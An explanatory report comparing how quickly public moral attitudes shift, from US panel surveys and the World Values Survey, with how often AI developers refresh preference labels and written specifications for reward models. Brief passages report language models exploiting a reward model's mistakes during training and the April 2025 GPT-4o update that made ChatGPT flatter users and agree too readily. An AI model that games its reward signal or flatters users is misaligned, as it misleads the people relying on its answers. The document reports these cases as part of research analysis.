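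Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all, but only the 2008–2012 panel gave clear evidence of lasting change, with a φ of 0.95. The president changed between that panel's first and second interviews, so the identically worded question was now about a different administration.

Attitudes toward gay rights were the main exception among moral questions. All six gay rights items showed updating, and the item on same-sex marriage showed some of the most in its group. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to unusual public attention and to political leaders, including Barack Obama, announcing support for same-sex marriage during those years. Some items on abortion and on the morality of premarital and teenage sex also showed updating, but few people changed their minds, and neither public attention nor political leadership explains the changes well.

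Age mattered less than theories of impressionable youth predict. Of the 108 items with any sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older people. In most of these the younger group updated more, and on some, including political ideology and whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. The older group updated more on eight items, such as whether elderly parents should live with their children, a question that many people may not consider seriously until it affects them.

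In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) found significant shifts in attitudes among people aged 60 and over as well as among those aged 18 to 39. They followed birth cohorts, groups of people born in the same years, through 25 General Social Surveys from 1972 to 2004.

### How fast replacement can move a national figure

If most adults return to their baselines, national opinion has to change mainly as generations do. A small calculation gives the speed. Suppose the adult population consists of 60 equally large year groups, aged 18 to 77. Each year the oldest group dies and a new one turns 18, so one adult in 60 is replaced. If nobody changes their mind,

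yearly change = (share of new adults who agree − share of departing adults who agree) / 60

The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries in 1972, including 55% of those aged 45 or older and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. If 55% of departing adults and 25% of new ones support a ban, the formula gives a fall of half a point a year. Actual support fell to about a quarter over 47 years, or slightly less than 0.4 points a year, while opinion within each generation hardly changed. The decline was slower than half a point a year because, over time, more of the deaths were among people who had been 27 to 44 in 1972. Only 37% of them had supported a ban, so replacing them lowered the national figure by 0.2 points a year.

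At half a point a year, generational replacement takes 14 years to produce the seven-point difference needed to detect a change between two Gallup polls. Public opinion would move only 1.5 points in the three years after an annotator made a label, so three-year-old labels on questions like this one are barely out of date.

The formula also limits how fast replacement can change opinion. If every departing adult opposed something and every new adult supported it, support would rise by 100/60, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls has risen at about this rate over the long run, so replacement alone could explain that trend only if the oldest and youngest adults had disagreed completely for a quarter of a century.

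### Generations compared across 283 variables

The panels cover only four years each, but Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, used the whole General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018 to compare differences between generations with changes within them. He included every suitable question that the survey had asked at least four times over at least 20 years, which gave 283 variables.

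For each variable, Hout measured how much a person's birth cohort improves a prediction of their answer once the survey year is known, and how much the survey year adds once the cohort is known. The survey covered 118 birth years but only 32 survey years, so he grouped the birth years into 32 cohorts to keep the comparison fair. The scores below are the square roots of the extra share of the variation that cohort or survey year explains, so 0.29 means about 8%.

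| Variable | Between cohorts | Within cohorts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil liberties for an atheist | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Premarital sex | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Man as breadwinner | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Same-sex relations | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Legal marijuana | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The difference between cohorts was larger for 195 of the 283 variables, or 69%. In the early 1970s, for example, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of those born around 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Both groups largely kept their views for life.

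Hout's scores measure how well birth cohort and survey year predict individual answers, not each one's share of the national trend. A large gap between generations changes the national figure only as fast as older people die and younger people come of age. The 69% therefore supports the idea that people differ mainly by generation, but it doesn't mean that generational replacement caused 69% of social change.

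Gaps this wide make annotators' ages important. If a developer hired mostly people in their twenties after years of hiring older ones, its labels could shift in one refresh cycle by as much as the public shifts in decades. A developer who kept the same annotators for many years would have the opposite problem, because they would grow older while the public gained new adults.

Change within cohorts is also easier to reverse. Hout found that support for legal marijuana fell in every cohort during the 1980s and then rose from the 1990s on. Abortion is the clearest case of opinion changing without much generational replacement. According to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, generations differ very little, but opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal during the 1990s and more conservative again by the early 2000s. It has since drifted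 towards support for legal abortion. Each of these shifts went on for years, so a developer who collected labels throughout one could easily have mistaken it for a lasting change.

### Same-sex marriage and marijuana

Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey and others from a long-running election survey, and found that none had changed as much or as quickly as opinion on same-sex marriage. Support for it rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, or 1.7 points a year, which is the fastest change that generational replacement alone could produce.

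A published decomposition gives replacement a smaller role. Big Think, reporting on an article in *Social Science Quarterly*, says that replacement accounted for only a third of the change in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006. This fits the calculation for library books. Support for same-sex marriage was 39% in 2008, having risen about 1.4 points a year since 1988. A third of that is slightly under half a point a year, which is what replacement produces when the oldest and youngest adults differ by about 30 points.

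Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, review earlier research and conclude that change within cohorts has been much more important than replacement. They use a decomposition method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989, which fits this equation to people's answers:

answer = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

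The slope b is the yearly change in answers among people born in the same year. The slope c is how much people's answers differ from those of people born a year earlier. Multiplying b by the years elapsed gives the change within cohorts, and multiplying c by the rise in the population's average birth year gives the effect of replacement. If b is 1 point, c is 0.5 points and the average birth year rises by one each year, support grows by 1.5 points a year, a third of it from replacement.

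The two effects can also cancel out. Keleher and Smith report that between 1973 and 1991 the share of Americans who thought same-sex relations were always wrong stayed between 70% and 78%. In Hout's data, cohorts already differed widely in those years, but people within them were becoming less accepting, which offset replacement. After about 1990, both effects increased acceptance, and by 2004 the share had fallen to 57%.

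Rosenfeld suggests two reasons for the turn. Bill Clinton promised support for gay rights during his 1992 presidential campaign, and in the 1990s many more Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. Both fit the timing, but *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2019) argues that only data on the same individuals over time can show what changed their minds.

The rise in support for legalising marijuana is harder to reconcile with the panel results. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of updating and concluded that replacement had driven most of the recent change. But Hout reports that support for legalisation rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018. That is 1.6 points a year, almost the fastest change that replacement alone could produce. Since people born after the 1950s also differed little from those born in 1954 in any given year, many people must have changed their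 minds.

The explanation may be the constant α in the three-wave equation. If everyone becomes one step more favourable between interviews, α absorbs the whole shift and φ stays at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limit. The later models have a similar one, because one version of the settled model also lets the average answer change between interviews. Vaisey and Kiley checked a stricter version in which the average never moves, and it fitted 83% of the 536 sets acceptably, so shifts of this kind were probably uncommon. But they matter most to a developer, because a drift shared by the whole public makes old labels wrong on average, whereas individual wavering mostly cancels out across many annotators.

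Replacement is also too slow to be the main cause of the fall in acceptance of gay relations since 2022. Gallup's figure dropped nine points in four years, more than two points a year. If people who reached adulthood in those years were more accepting than those who died, replacement raised the figure, and acceptance within generations must have fallen by more than nine points. Downey's *Sexual morality* finds a small rise in opposition in the General Social Survey since 2020, so the two surveys agree at least on direction. The General Social Survey's marriage question is less reliable for this comparison, because Rosenfeld's *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (2023) found accidental wording changes in the data released for 2021 and 2022.

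Judging by the panels, the best guess on most subjects is that attitudes will return to their baseline. The panels support that guess least on gay rights, where more people than usual made lasting changes. The three-wave panels ended in 2014, so they can't show whether the people who turned against gay relations after 2022 had become more accepting a decade earlier or had never fully accepted them.

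## The World Values Survey: how fast values move across countries

Gallup and the General Social Survey poll only Americans, but companies usually offer the same language model to people in many countries. The World Values Survey covers far more countries. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) reports that the share of adults who consider homosexuality justifiable ranges, across 23 countries, from 2% in Nigeria and Indonesia to 81% in Sweden. The speed of change also varies widely, and on some questions countries are moving in opposite directions.

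### Seven waves and a ten-point scale

Researchers have completed seven waves of the World Values Survey since 1981, about five years apart. A sister programme, the European Values Study, has completed five, about nine years apart. Our World in Data merges the two because they share many questions. Between 2017 and 2022 the two programmes interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

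Like Gallup, the national teams survey new people each time, except for the Dutch team, whose project page, *World Value Survey*, describes a panel covering 2012, 2020 and 2026. Some countries miss waves, and not every wave includes every question, as *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* points out.

On the ten-point "justifiable" scale, only the two ends have labels, so analysts must decide where acceptance begins. King's College London counts answers from 8 to 10. Other researchers count 7 to 10 or average the answers. If many people in a country moved from 2 to 6, the average would rise sharply, but King's figure wouldn't change. How fast attitudes appear to change therefore depends partly on how the analyst scores the answers.

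The eighth wave of the World Values Survey is behind schedule: the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* gives 2024 to 2026 as the plan, but the final report that now accompanies Alexander (2022), *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, projects that the wave will finish by the end of 2028. Interviewers questioned 4,000 South Africans in seven languages in late 2024. The European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) commits the two programmes to a joint survey in Europe in 2026, and its *Survey 2026* reports that the first country began interviewing in December 2025. In May 2026 the news page on the World Values Survey site still listed no release of eighth-wave data, so the newest comparable figures for most countries are between four and nine years old.

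### What a gap of several years hides

The long gaps between World Values Survey waves suit measuring slow, lasting change. With 1,000 people in each wave, two results near 50% must differ by at least 4.4 points, or more after weighting, to be distinguishable from sampling error. A change that large takes about one interval between waves if opinion moves one point a year, and two if it moves half a point a year.

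Two surveys show the average rate of change between them, but not the path opinion took. In Germany, after decades of little change, the share of adults who thought euthanasia justifiable rose from 26% in 2008 to 57% in 2017, an average of 3.4 points a year. Opinion may have risen steadily, jumped in a single year, or climbed above 57% and come partway back. If opinion rises and then falls back between surveys, it can even look stable, as American opinion on gay relations would have if Gallup had asked only in 2016 and 2026.

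Short swings usually fall between waves, but a swing that lasts a year has roughly a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a survey held every five years. If it does, analysts cannot tell that it is temporary until the next wave, and they might read a 15-point swing as a trend of three points a year.

In Britain, the share of people who thought casual sex justifiable rose from 27% to 42% between 2018 and 2022, and the share who said so of prostitution rose from 9% to 17%. Acceptance of suicide rose six points in four years, after rising five points in the 24 years to 2005. The British may have become more permissive about several unrelated things at once, or the way people answered the survey may have changed. Two readings four years apart aren't enough to tell which, but the next British round should help. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute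 at King's, announces funding for it in 2026.

### Rising, flat and falling

Acceptance of homosexuality in Britain rose much faster after 2009 than before. The share who called it justifiable was 12% in 1981, 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022. The table compares Britain with Peru and with the United States, where Gallup, using a differently worded question, found a recent fall.

| Country | Period | Acceptance | Change per year |
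| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 1981–2009 | 12% to 33% | +0.75 points |
| Britain | 2009–2022 | 33% to 66% | +2.54 points |
| Peru | since the 1990s | no lasting change | about 0 |
| United States (Gallup) | 2022–2026 | 71% to 62% | −2.25 points |

British attitudes in the later period changed much faster than the 1.7 points a year that cohort replacement alone could produce, so many people must have changed their minds. Among people born before the end of the Second World War, the figure rose from 7% in 1981 to 44% in 2022. Differences in who survived to be interviewed could explain some of that rise, but hardly most of it.

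Peru's zero is a net figure. A London School of Economics analysis of Latin America (LSE, 2022) describes improvements in Peru followed by declines, with the caveat that year-to-year changes may be sampling error. It found that attitudes elsewhere in the region had generally become more accepting over the long run.

Opinion within one country also moves at different speeds on different subjects. From 1981 to 2022, British acceptance of divorce rose by 1.1 points a year and acceptance of abortion by 0.8. The share who would excuse fare dodging stayed near 2%, and the share who would excuse cheating on taxes fell from 7% to 1%.

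### Countries moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values moved in the same direction at the same speed, which would keep the distances between countries the same. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part in at least two waves. Of the 1,011 items in the survey's combined file, they used the 40 about values that appeared in all seven waves.

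The study converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers for each country. For each item and wave, it then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which measures how widely the countries are spread. Suppose three countries have averages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and later 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The standard deviation doubles, although no country's average has fallen and one has stayed the same.

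The spread between countries grew over time for 27 of the 40 items. The seven that diverged most were largely moral questions: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether obedience is an important quality in a child. From the first wave to the last, the spread rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

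Averages for Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards individual choice on these seven items, while those for Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable. Some pairs of countries moved in opposite directions. The share of respondents who chose obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in Australia's first survey to 18% in its most recent one, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

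The 141% increase may be overstated because the early waves covered few countries. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had data from 11 countries for the first wave and 52 for the seventh, and a larger, more varied group will usually be more spread out. To check for this, they followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. Those countries moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but no further in the 2010s. This supports the finding that countries diverged, though the size of the increase remains uncertain. It also suggests that the divergence has slowed.

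Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that another set of questions might have given a different answer, and that the samples can miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

### Similar directions, unequal speeds

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They combined the two values surveys with the International Social Survey Programme, another repeated international survey, and estimated how opinion changed on 33 moral questions in 94 societies. They then split the societies at random into two halves, 300 times, and compared how far opinion on each question had moved in each half. The correlation between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95.

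The two results are compatible, because countries whose values change in the same direction at different speeds can still grow further apart. Strimling and colleagues also found faster change in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness than on arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. But a country that moved in the opposite direction would barely affect a correlation between the averages of two large groups, so the correlation can't rule out exceptions. Strimling and colleagues warn that estimates for single societies are very noisy and sometimes rest on only two surveys.

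Strimling and colleagues measured change in log odds, the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by about 0.65 per decade on average. A rise of that size would take one country from 50% acceptance to 66%, and another from 5% to 9%. The gap between them would grow from 45 points to 57, even though both had moved equally fast in log odds. This effect may account for some of the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev measured, since acceptance started very low in many countries.

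The direction of change is partly predictable. Strimling and colleagues propose that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuade only some people, so opinion drifts towards the side that the first kind of argument supports. They had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate which arguments fitted each side of each question, and the ratings correlated at 0.63 with the measured change. The prediction was most clearly wrong on equal rights for legal immigrants, where support fell instead of growing. They suggest that rising migration changed the issue itself, which their theory doesn't cover.

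### Whether answers from different countries are comparable

These comparisons assume that people in different countries understand a question in the same way, but translation can break that assumption. In 2014, Pew Research Center withdrew its Chinese data on whether belief in God is necessary for morality because the question was mistranslated in the Chinese questionnaire. The World Values Survey is separate from Pew's surveys, but it faces the same risk in dozens of languages.

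*Emancipating Sexuality* examines the survey's questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce in 93 societies and finds that the answers form a single dimension both within and across cultural zones. If people in one region had badly misunderstood one of these questions, their answers to it would probably not have fit this pattern. A translation that made all three behaviours sound slightly worse would still fit it, so the finding is better evidence that people understood the questions similarly than that the exact differences in level between societies are accurate.

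People may also use the scale differently, with some preferring the ends and others staying near the middle whatever their views. This distorts comparisons of countries' averages more than comparisons of how fast those averages change, because a stable habit largely cancels out when an analyst subtracts a country's earlier average from its later one. Changes in the habit don't cancel out. Most interviews take place face to face in the respondent's home, according to WVS Indonesia, and people may hide an unpopular opinion from an interviewer. As the stigma fades, they may admit to views they already held, and the survey would then record more change than took place.

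Changes in the sample or the procedure can also look like changes in values. Strimling and colleagues left Arab respondents out of one Israeli series because the earliest samples hadn't included them, and used only the Flemish part of Belgium for a similar reason. Jackson and Medvedev found that interviewers hadn't always enforced the limit of five when people chose important qualities in a child, which would inflate the share choosing qualities such as obedience. They removed the 20,380 people who had chosen more than five, about 5% of the sample, but including them gave the same results.

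These replies make the large differences hard to dismiss. An error of a few points could hide a small difference in speed, but it could hardly explain why Australia and Pakistan moved about 20 points in opposite directions on obedience.

### One refresh cycle for many countries

If a developer wanted new labels whenever public opinion on homosexuality had moved by five points, it would need them every two years at Britain's recent rate of change. At Britain's rate before 2009, it would need them after nearly seven years, and for Peru it would not need them at all. Any single interval would be too long for some countries and needlessly short for others.

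Frequent updates can also make a reward model worse for some of its users. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale, the average answer on homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Suppose a developer collected labels only in Canada and, as a simplification, that the labels matched the Canadian averages. The table shows how far the labels would be from public opinion in each place in 2020.

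| Labels | Distance from Canadian opinion | Distance from Hong Kong opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian, from 2000 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Canadian, from 2020 | 0 | 0.30 |

The refresh makes the labels exactly right for Canada but puts them six times further from opinion in Hong Kong than the old ones were. Real annotators come from more than one country, but the same problem would occur to a lesser degree whenever most of them lived where opinion was moving fastest.

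Pooling labels from many countries can also hide opposite shifts within them. If a developer had drawn half its labels on obedience from Australia and half from Pakistan, the pooled share in favour would have been 35.5% at the first surveys and 33.5% at the latest. A developer who monitored only the pooled share might conclude that the old labels were still good, even though the two countries had each moved by 17 points or more in opposite directions.

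Updating labels on a separate schedule for each of 76 countries would be expensive. Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest that a developer could save money by grouping labels by region and income and refreshing each group at its own pace. Countries of similar wealth had similar values in every wave, and the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength from the first wave to the seventh. To group labels this way, the developer would need to have recorded the date of each label and where each annotator lived.

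## How often AI laboratories collect new preference data, and why

At the pace American opinion on gay relations moved before 2022, preference labels on the subject would fall two points behind the public in about 16 months, and labels on most other moral subjects would take much longer. AI laboratories have collected new labels far more often than that, in some projects every week, because their own language models kept changing. They hardly ever mentioned public opinion.

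### From 19 retrainings in one run to six rounds

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case in which OpenAI collected new preference data during a single training run. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Annotators at the contractor Scale AI chose the best of four outputs. For the summarising task, they kept labelling the newest summaries while the model trained.

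The team trained the reward model before the run began and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each time they started its final layer afresh and went once through every label collected so far. A formula set the pace of labelling. After a fraction x of the run, annotators should have supplied this share of the additional labels:

1 − (1 − x)²

Half of the additional labels were therefore due in the first 29% of the run, and three-quarters by the halfway point.

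Anthropic moved to collecting preference data roughly every week, for about five weeks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this "iterated online" training. In each round, crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) chatted with the best language model the researchers could train and compared its replies. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the old and new labels together and used it to train the next language model.

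To test whether the new labels were worth collecting, Bai and colleagues trained two language models on equal numbers of labels, about 44,000 each. One set covered only replies from the earliest models. The other drew equally on replies from the earliest models, an improved version and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues caution that better labeling may explain part of the gain, because their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved at the task.

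Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the last had 249,356, and the total was about 1.4 million. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, each with new preference labels on replies from its latest models.

| Project | Refresh cycle | Labels used to train the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues (OpenAI, 2019) | 19 retrainings in one run | all collected so far |
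| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | about weekly, for about five weeks | old and new mixed |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | weekly, 14 batches | Meta's own, plus older public datasets |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | six rounds | all available |

### Output shift

Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting preference data because, if training changes the language model a great deal, a reward model that has only seen the original model's outputs "will suffer a large distributional shift". In this output shift, the reward model has to score a kind of text that its labels never covered.

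Suppose annotators compare replies of 50 to 100 words from an early language model, and usually choose the longer one because it answers more of the question. The reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, and training on those scores leads the language model to write 400 words when 100 would be enough. The annotators never compared replies that long, so the reward model extends the pattern it learned from shorter ones. It might score the 400-word reply 1.5 points above the 100-word one, which predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose it, when only 40 would.

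Nobody's taste has changed in this example. New labels on the long replies would correct the error, but relabeling the old, short replies would not, even years later.

Training also pushes language models toward such errors, because replies that the reward model overrates earn high scores. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their labels in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained language models against the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two reward models gave similar scores at the start, but after about 150,000 training samples the first was giving higher scores than the second, because the language models had begun to exploit mistakes peculiar to the first.

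The size of the problem depends on the task. In OpenAI's experiments, people preferred summaries from the model trained with continuous labelling to those from a model trained only on early labels in 71% of comparisons. In the story tasks, continuous labelling made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because those tasks needed very little data.

Meta also cited changes in the model's outputs as its reason for collecting Llama 2's preference data in weekly batches. Collection lasted 14 weeks, too short a time for changes in moral attitudes to matter. At 1.5 points a year, opinion would have moved about 0.4 points between the first batch and the last.

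Unlike output shift, which stops when training stops, moral change continues after the developer releases the model. By then, output shift no longer gives the developer a reason to collect labels.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) do mention changing preferences in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built a test for reward models from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed language models. They say they could repeat the collection at any time to reflect new models and "any changes in human preference". But this data is for testing reward models, not training them. They also removed conversations that a moderation filter flagged as potentially harmful, which probably took out many of the morally contested ones.

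### New labels and old labels together

Developers tend to keep old preference labels, so their data can be old on average even if they collect new labels often. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 labels every month and never discards any. After three years, the average label is about a year and a half old. The average is nearly the same if the developer instead adds 300,000 every quarter. To lower it much, the developer would have to drop old labels or give them less weight in training.

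The labels Meta collected for Llama 2 were recent because each batch was larger than the one before. The last four batches held 55% of the labels, and if the batches came in consecutive weeks, the average label was less than four weeks old when the last batch arrived. But Meta also used older public datasets. It trained its first reward models on them while it was still collecting its own labels, and it kept them in the training data partly because it thought they might help the reward model generalise.

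For Llama 3, Meta used preference data of different ages at different training steps. It trained a reward model on all the preference data available at the time, used that model to pick the best of 10 to 30 replies to each request, and trained the language model on the chosen replies. A second step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on preference data, without a reward model. For this step Meta relied mainly on the most recent batches, so that the training examples would resemble the latest model's output.

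In Anthropic's project, the weekly cycle did not include the harmlessness labels, which had the most moral content. Crowdworkers labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two replies.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
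| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Improved version | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated weekly | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic trained a new reward model each week but collected no harmlessness labels during that phase. About 95% of the harmlessness labels covered replies from the earliest models.

### A dataset from 2022, still in use

Anthropic published these labels, which researchers call HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on all of the harmlessness labels, along with its own.

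Researchers were still training on HH-RLHF in 2026. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used benchmarks in alignment research. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses about 71,000 of its pairs for training, and *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses 112,000, partly to train a new reward model. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the dataset.

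Old labels do little harm in this kind of work because these papers compare training methods, which is easier with a fixed dataset. The labels' age would matter if someone used the resulting reward model in a product, or took a good score on HH-RLHF as evidence that a method captures what people want now.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes each training example in the dataset as the usual request with a preferred and a rejected reply, and no date. Later users can judge the data's age only from the date of the paper that introduced it, April 2022, but that date can't show which labels came first.

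Other public datasets include more timing information. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built from votes on Reddit comments, records when users posted each comment, though not when others voted on it. A set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations released in 2023 has a timestamp for every comparison, so a developer could use it without modification to estimate label age.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Amazon, presents a full training recipe that starts from an openly available language model. The last stage uses 75,815 requests from HH-RLHF without their labels. The language model wrote new replies, and a reward model from 2025 scored them. The requests were about four years old, and the judgments behind the scores were at least a year old.

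Before training, Chang and colleagues also had the 2025 reward model score the original replies. Those that annotators had chosen in or before 2022 averaged −4.23, and those they had rejected averaged −8.41, so the newer reward model tended to agree with the old labels. This is only weak evidence that the old moral judgments still hold, because the averages cover every subject and moral questions may be a small part of them. The reward model may also have trained on these same pairs, since it learned from a large mixture of public preference data.

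### Open reward models and AI graders

The company Skywork AI made the reward model that Amazon borrowed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on the best 26 million.

People took part only in the first stage, which produced about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled others, using the human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeated this eight times, each time looking for more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, which supplied most of the data, language models and the reward model did all the labelling and filtering.

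This process corrects errors, but it could also preserve old judgments. In the second stage, pairs on which the reward model was already confident went into the training set without relabelling. If attitudes on some subject had changed since people made the original labels, the reward model could confidently keep the outdated ones. Before labelling, Liu and colleagues had language models describe each pair by its task, objectivity and controversiality, the qualities a good reply should have and the guideline for judging it, but not by its date.

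Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on a leading test of reward models shared a base model or had very similar training data. They took this as a sign of "stagnant progress" in open preference data since September 2024. If several open reward models have similar moral blind spots, comparing them won't reveal which are out of date.

Label age is harder to define when AI models do the grading. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels at any stage. When they trained their model to follow instructions, a language model judged its replies against a rubric, a written list of what a good reply must do. In the web-search stage, another language model checked answers against the correct ones.

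When an AI model grades answers to moral questions, even a new grade may reflect views that date from the model's own training. A developer could therefore replace every label each week and still reproduce opinions from several years ago. This is unlikely to cause trouble when the model grades factual answers.

### Written specifications

A developer can give an AI grader written moral principles, and can then change the standard by editing the document. Anthropic introduced this approach, called constitutional AI, in December 2022. A language model compares two replies using a principle from a written list, called a constitution, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels.

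Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a completely rewritten one in January 2026, 32 months later. In between, it made at least one smaller change, adding a principle on respect for disability rights for Claude 3 in March 2024. That principle came from an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for an AI system.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024 and said it intended to use it as guidance for the people who produce RLHF data. It published new versions on 12 February, 11 April, 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025. The average gap between versions was just under four months, and the shortest was 45 days.

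These revisions are a second cycle of updates, alongside the collection of labels, and OpenAI makes them much more often than a survey could detect a change in public morals. Even at the pace at which attitudes changed before 2022, two Gallup polls had to be almost five years apart to show a change. The revisions seem to respond to events closer to the product. Those of October and December 2025, for example, dealt with users in mental distress and users under 18.

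Written standards are easier to track than labels because anyone can see their dates and compare versions. But a new version doesn't guarantee new judgments. If a principle tells the grader to prefer the more respectful reply, for example, whether a joke about someone's religion counts as respectful still depends on what the grader learned in training. The publication date also doesn't show when, or how fully, a company used the new version to train its models.

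### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings arrive faster than any batch of labels. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use those ratings as a training signal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering, so that it praised poor ideas and agreed too readily with users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

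OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its tests before release, including a trial with some users, had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders lacked the data to check how much of the problem came from the ratings.

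What happened with flattery could also happen with a swing in moral opinion. People approve of a reply in the moment and may think differently later. If the newest approvals carry a lot of weight in training, the model will follow opinion to its most extreme point.

A swing in moral opinion would also be harder to notice in a model than the flattery was. Users complained about the flattery within days because it struck them as odd, but many would share the new moral view and find a model that had adopted it reasonable. Ratings and user trials would then look good for as long as the swing lasted.

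### New annotators and new instructions

Even if a developer dates every label, it could mistake a change in who does the labeling for a change in public moral attitudes. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their early crowdworkers, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They kept working with those whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated. Most were Americans recruited through a single website.

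Twenty people are too few to represent public opinion, however many labels each one makes. Suppose 62% of the public accepts some behaviour, and a developer hires 20 random people, who each always label according to their own view. The share of accepting labels would have a standard error of about 11 points. If the developer then replaced all 20, the two groups could differ by 30 points by chance.

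A developer would need more than 200 randomly chosen annotators in each year to have even about a 50% chance of detecting a fall as large as the nine points Gallup recorded on gay relations after 2022. Frick and colleagues used votes from 6,120 people, which would be more than enough, but visitors to Chatbot Arena are volunteers, and the mix of visitors may change from year to year.

Even people trying to apply the same standard often disagree. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale AI's annotators 38% of the time on the sentiment of story continuations and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, where guessing would give 50%. A developer that moved labelling from its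 own staff to a contractor would therefore immediately get different labels for many comparisons.

Preference labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while Meta wrote guidelines for Llama 2, with separate ones for safety. If Meta's safety labels from 2023 proved stricter than Anthropic's harmlessness labels from 2022, the cause could be the guidelines, the annotators or the replies they were comparing. One year of moral change would be among the least likely explanations.

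Differences of this kind can appear within one project. Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators to write simple requests at first and harder ones later. As the model improved, annotators also reported more near-ties between replies. A weekly plot of these labels would show a clear trend, although the public's values had no time to change.

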